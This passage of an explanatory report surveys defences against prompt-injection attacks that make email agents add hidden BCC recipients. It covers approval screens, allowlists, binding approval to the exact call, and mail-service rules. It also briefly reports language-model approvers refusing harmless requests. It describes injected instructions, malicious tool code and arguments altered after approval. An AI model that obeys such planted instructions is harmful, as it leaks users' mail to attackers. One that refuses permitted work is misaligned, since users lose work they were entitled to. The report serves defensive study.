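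A recipient check has to compare the address or its domain, because a name is easy to copy. In one test, the user asked the agent to write to Sarah, and the attacker used an outside address that began with "sarah". A check that matched only the name would have accepted that address.

Irshad and colleagues tested 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks, mostly on five open-weight models. Attacks succeeded 78 per cent of the time with no approval step and 72 per cent with an approval prompt that repeated the web page's own button label. No attacks succeeded with the new screen. Agents completed 78 per cent of legitimate tasks with it, compared with 80 per cent with no approval step.

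The zero shows that the warnings appeared when they should, but not that people would obey them, because a program played the user and refused every request that carried a warning. The program also never blocked a legitimate task, though in those tasks the recipient was either internal or named by the user. An agent that looks up a client's address from a name would probably cause more false warnings.

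This prototype may also fail to show a BCC recipient. Its published algorithm goes through the form's fields and keeps only one recipient, so each new address replaces the last. If the BCC field came before the To field, the supervisor's address would replace the attacker's, and the screen would not show the attacker's address. A version for email would have to keep a list of recipients.

Willison argues that a host should also show users each tool's description and alert them if the description later changes. This could expose an altered description before it leads an agent to redirect any mail, but it would miss changes to the tool's code that leave the description the same.

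### Clutter and unexpected values

One objection to showing every field is that people stop reading long screens, and those who approve dozens of messages a day may start to click through without checking them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent.

The results from Hossain and colleagues help to separate the cost of showing arguments from the cost of showing everything. Their participants rated the workload of each approval screen, and answered questions about what the action would do:

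| Approval screen | Workload score | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | 27.3 | 57.1% |
| Exact arguments added | 31.6 | 67.9% |
| Restriction and log added | 44.3 | 76.7% |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 43.0 | 81.7% |

Adding the exact arguments raised the workload score by about four points, and adding the user's restriction and the agent's history raised it by almost 13 more. Showing all the recipients therefore seems to add fairly little work. Most of the extra effort came from reading what the agent had done earlier, which an approver doesn't need to do to spot an unrequested BCC address.

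Showing too little is also risky. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who sometimes overlooks differences, and compared their full screen with one that showed only the payee and the amount, leaving out details such as an email's extra recipient. When the agent's descriptions were honest, 20 per cent of attacks succeeded with the partial screen and 6 per cent with the full one.

One answer to the objection is that a screen can show every filled-in field but emphasise only the unexpected ones. This differs from asking for fewer approvals. In another simulation, Kodathala and colleagues assumed that every prompt makes a user more likely to approve the next one. Asking about every action let 35 per cent of attacks succeed, and asking only about amounts and new payees let 31 per cent through. But 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that no longer needed approval. Fewer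 prompts made the simulated user more alert, but the attacks that skipped approval nearly cancelled that benefit. Emphasis avoids this problem because the user still sees every message.

The reply is convincing for ordinary email because To, CC and BCC fit on a few lines. The host can always show them, collapse the identifiers and put its warning beside an unfamiliar outside address. For approvals in general, AWS similarly advises highlighting the key factors and keeping the full context available.

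Emphasizing unexpected values works less well when they are common. A salesperson whose agent writes to new people every day would see the warning on almost every message and soon ignore it. Emphasis also doesn't help when the recipient is right but the contents are wrong, as with the invoice file in the study by Hossain and colleagues.

No large product seemed to have solved this problem by May 2026. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identified screening by risk as the only approach claimed to offer both few prompts and high security, and found no product that used it.

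### Rules outside the model

Software can block an address without relying on a person to notice it. The usual method is an allowlist of permitted addresses or domains. The software collects every To, CC and BCC address from the agent's proposed message and rejects the whole message if any address doesn't match the list. A planted instruction can change what the model writes, but it can't make ordinary code skip the check.

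The check is simple, but it's easy to leave out a field. A guide from Nylas, a company that sells email connections to developers, includes sample code that checks the To, CC and BCC lists. The guide also recommends a trial mode in which the agent writes messages without sending them and a person reviews the recipients, but the sample trial mode returns only the To addresses. Another Nylas guide tells developers to check all three lists, but its code passes only the To list to the check. A developer who copied that code would block an attacker's address in To but miss it in BCC. Neither guide's code checks the reply address.

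In the supervisor example, a list containing only the company's domain would stop the BCC. It wouldn't stop a copy to a colleague's hacked account or an email to the wrong person at the company. Nylas concedes that a fixed list doesn't suit an agent that has to write to any potential customer, and recommends human approval and volume limits for such agents instead.

A less rigid rule can send doubtful addresses to a person. A Microsoft specification lets policies outside the model allow an action, warn about it, deny it or escalate it. An organisation could therefore let internal mail through and ask for approval only when a message has an outside recipient.

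#### Rules that depend on the task

An allowlist for one task can be much shorter than one for the whole account. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes a rule that accepts an email only if its recipient is the one named in the user's task. If the call fails, the agent has to try again. Such a rule would block even a BCC to a colleague unless the user had asked for it.

Recipients are harder to limit when a task takes addresses from other documents. Another rule in *Environment Steering* lets an agent add somebody to an event if their address appears in a meeting request. According to the rule's error message, the address must not come from a prompt injection, but a simple search for the address in the email doesn't show whether it belongs to a real guest or was planted.

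*Agenra* (2026) offers a safer approach to a task much like sending the report. The application requires in advance that the recipient's address come from a designated directory. The software stores the address, compares it with the recipient in the call and permits one send. An instruction in an old email can't change the directory. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applies a related principle to individual arguments by never counting text that a tool returns as the user's consent.

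An automatic check can test for the wrong thing even when the policy behind it is worded correctly. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into automatic checks. One policy said that the agent must not forward content from an inbox or file to an address the user hadn't named. The system turned it into a check for links in the message body, which would miss a hidden recipient, though a separate rule happened to cover the recipient. An organisation should therefore test its finished rules with an outside address in each field.

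#### Tools that leave out risky options

A tool's designer can also leave out the option an attacker needs. If a mail tool has no BCC argument, the model can't fill one in. *L3M* (2026) describes software for running agents in which the tool for sending messages between agents has no sender argument. The host fills in the sender, so the model can't falsify it. The Drive-sharing tool without a public-link option works the same way.

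Nylas suggests giving the agent a tool for creating drafts but none for sending them. The user then sends each message from a mail program. This takes an extra click per message and works only if the user looks at the recipient fields before sending.

For replies, Nylas advises developers to take the recipients from the original message instead of letting the model choose them. This stops an instruction in the message body from adding a stranger. But Nylas's sample method also accepts the original message's Reply-To address, so a developer would still have to compare that address with the From address to stop reply-address fraud.

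None of these limits can catch a BCC that the tool's own code adds later, a stored reply address or an existing forwarding rule.

### Binding the approval to the call

A person can approve a call based on an accurate screen and still get a different result if somebody changes the call before it runs. A binding prevents this by making the host refuse any call that differs from the approved one.

#### Consent Integrity

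In June 2026, Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, gave a name and a definition to the broader property that an approval should have. Consent Integrity borrows from digital signing, where the document on the screen must match the one the user signs. It has four conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | In the supervisor example |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful rendering | Trusted software draws the screen from the action itself | The recipients come from the call, not the agent's summary |
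| Faithfulness | The screen includes every fact that matters for security, even a disguised one | The BCC address is visible |
| Trusted path | The agent can't alter, cover or answer the screen | The agent can't press "Approve" |
| Binding to execution | No other action can run under the same approval | Nobody can add a BCC afterwards |

Weng accepts that no software can fully explain every action. In the practical version of the property, software that can't interpret something must therefore label it "uninspectable" instead of presenting it as safe.

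Weng's prototype checked shell commands (the typed instructions that coding agents use to operate a computer), not email. Of 1,330 commands in a public catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary programs, it identified a specific danger in 405, marked 792 as impossible to inspect, and passed 133 (10.0 per cent) without a warning. Of those 133, 85 were less serious because they only wrote to places such as temporary folders.

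The prototype was much less practical on normal work. It marked 87.0 per cent of a second catalogue of 28,798 everyday commands as uninspectable. Only 4.1 per cent passed without a prompt, so a user would have had to approve nearly every command.

Both results come from the prototype's list of trusted programs. Every abuse that passed silently used a program on the list, while most of the uninspectable everyday commands used programs that weren't on it. Adding programs to the list would reduce the prompts but let more abuses through, and removing programs would do the opposite. Weng argues that software which looks only at the command can't avoid this trade-off.

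The percentages probably don't apply to email. A shell command can start almost any program, whereas a mail call has a short set of named arguments, so software can read a BCC address without guessing what it does. A list of trusted recipients could still create the same trade-off, since a BCC to any address on the list would pass without a warning.

The prototype also implements only part of the definition. It draws the screen and binds the approval, and it refused all three altered commands in a small test. Weng assumed that the screen was protected and that a barrier would stop an agent from bypassing the check, but did not build either protection.

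#### Signing one exact call

Kodathala and colleagues build more of the system in their October 2026 proposal, which has two parts called effect binding and trusted rendering. The agent sends its tool call to a gateway, a program on a separate machine that the agent can't control. The gateway turns the call into a standard record of the tool, the arguments and every recipient, then calculates a digest, a short code that changes if any part of the record changes.

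The user's phone shows a screen generated from that record. If the user approves, the phone signs a value that includes the digest, using a key stored on the phone. The gateway then runs its stored copy of the call. If the agent submits different arguments, the gateway refuses. Each approval expires and works only once.

Users can also allow similar actions later, but only for the same recipient, which avoids the problem with an "Always allow" button that covers every future email.

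The researchers proved the binding and single-use properties mathematically, under three assumptions: the user decides from the trusted part of the screen, nobody else can register the first key, and the page on the phone shows the same action that the phone signs. They then tested the system with scripted attacks, simulated users and the 15 language models:

| Test | Attacks that succeeded with weaker approval | Attacks that succeeded with the full system |
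|---|---|---|
| Changing the call after approval | 100% | 0% |
| False description, approver compares the screen with the task | 54% | 3% |
| False description, approver believes the agent's explanation | 54% | 54%, or 5% with the explanation removed |
| Language models as approvers | 70% | 2% |

Binding gave the clearest result because it doesn't depend on the approver paying attention. An accurate display helped only approvers who used it. A simulated user who trusted the agent's explanation did no better with the new screen, which is a good reason to leave the explanation out.

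The language models also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests when they saw the full screen. Most of these refusals occurred because the test materials had placeholder text instead of a real message. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2 per cent. The result still suggests that extra detail gives approvers more to object to, including things that don't matter.

Two parts of the design helped less than expected. Approving on the phone was no better than approving on a trusted screen on the agent's own computer, although none of the tests involved a compromised display on that computer. Even with limits on repeated requests, an attacker who flooded a simulated user with prompts succeeded 45 to 60 per cent of the time.

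#### What existing software binds

Kodathala and colleagues also examined ten systems for building agents. Of the eight approval mechanisms in which they could measure binding, three passed, one passed in part and four failed. In LangGraph, Agno and Pydantic AI, anyone who could resume a paused task or supply its history could change the arguments after approval. In CrewAI, later code could change arguments that earlier code had approved. OpenAI's Agents SDK rejected a resumed task whose arguments differed.

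If the approved call only identifies a draft to send, somebody can add a BCC address to that draft without changing the call. The host therefore also has to bind the draft's contents, or fetch them again just before sending and compare them with what was approved. The browser prototype by Irshad and colleagues makes this late comparison, but only for the recipient and amount, so a mail version would need to compare every recipient field.

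Binding doesn't check whether the call is appropriate, so if the attacker is already in BCC when the person approves, the system will still send the attacker a copy. Binding also has no effect on the service's defaults or on a forwarding rule that somebody created earlier.

### Checks at the service

The mail service receives the message after the tool's code has run, so it can catch recipients that the approval screen couldn't show. Nylas' *Outbound restrictions for Agent Accounts* (2026) introduced such a check in April. A rule examines To, CC, BCC and the envelope before the message leaves, and can reject the whole message.

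A rule meant to block outside recipients may still let one through. A guide from Nylas recommends blocking a message when the recipient's domain "is not" the company's, and another Nylas guide describes this kind of rule as an allowlist. But according to the April announcement, "is not" applies only when none of the recipients match. In the supervisor example, the supervisor's address matches the company's domain, so by that wording the rule would not apply and the outside BCC would go through.

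An organisation should test the rule with one inside and one outside recipient before relying on it. A rule that blocks particular outside domains catches a BCC to any of them, as Nylas points out, but the organisation would have to know the attacker's domain in advance.

#### Logs and delays

A sent-mail log can reveal a copy that no rule blocked. The Model Context Protocol specification (2025) advises hosts to log the tools they use, and Nylas recommends recording every recipient of each message. Software can compare the recipients in the approved call with those in the log, which has to come from the mail service rather than the tool, and raise an alarm if the service delivered to anyone else.

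*ZoneClaw* (2026), which tests a defence against attacks on an agent's memory, checks for hidden copies by capturing the delivered message and examining the recipients in both the visible header and the envelope. In one recorded trial, the agent mentioned values that an attacker had planted, but the header and envelope listed only the intended recipient.

A log can't recover the first message, but frequent comparisons limit how many more follow, as they do with forwarding rules.

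If the service holds each message for a few minutes before sending, software can make the same comparison in time to cancel a message whose recipients differ from the approved ones. A delay without a comparison is much weaker, because a user who has just approved a normal-looking message has no reason to check it again. Delays also make urgent mail late, and they don't stop sharing permissions that take effect immediately.

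#### Administrator limits

Administrators can block some actions regardless of what the agent or tool requests. Exchange blocks automatic forwarding to outside addresses by default, which stops many harmful forwarding rules but not a BCC on an ordinary email. Banning public links would prevent the editable link in the example with Dana. Limiting outside calendar access would hide event details from strangers who aren't guests.

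These limits are dependable because they don't rely on anyone noticing a problem. They apply to employees as well as agents, so people who work with clients will need exceptions. They don't help against an attacker who controls an account inside the organisation.

### Two hidden copies compared

An email that sends the report to the supervisor may also BCC an attacker. The model may have written the BCC into the call, or the tool's code may have added it after approval, as postmark-mcp did. The table also includes the two changes that come from stored settings.

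| Measure | The model writes the BCC | The tool's code adds the BCC | Stored reply address | Existing forwarding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full display | Shows it, but a person has to refuse | Misses it | Shows it if the host fetches the setting | Shows it if the host lists the account's rules |
| Allowlist before the call runs | Blocks it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Binding of the call | Allows it if the person approved it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
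| Service rule that checks every recipient | Blocks it | Blocks it | Misses it unless it also checks Reply-To | May miss it, but a block on outside forwarding stops it |
| Comparison with the service's log | Finds it only if the person didn't approve it | Finds it after sending | Finds it only if the log includes Reply-To | Finds it only if the log includes forwarded copies |

The allowlist is the better defence against the BCC that the model adds because it doesn't rely on an approver who may be tired or in a hurry. Only the checks at the mail service work against the BCC that the tool's code adds, and they require the tool to send through a service that the organisation can control or inspect. A malicious tool could instead pass the report to the attacker over an ordinary internet connection, which mail rules and sent-mail logs would not detect.

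Binding could in principle also detect changes made by the tool's code. The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built can issue a short-lived token containing the digest of the approved call, which the receiving service can verify. If a mail service calculated its own digest from the message and envelope it received, an added BCC would cause a mismatch, and the service could refuse to deliver the message. The researchers don't report testing this with a mail service, and existing services would have to add support for it.

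An office whose agent writes only to colleagues can stop both hidden copies now with a service rule that rejects any message containing an outside address. A sales team can't use that rule, so it would have to show every recipient before sending and compare the approved recipients with the service's log afterwards.
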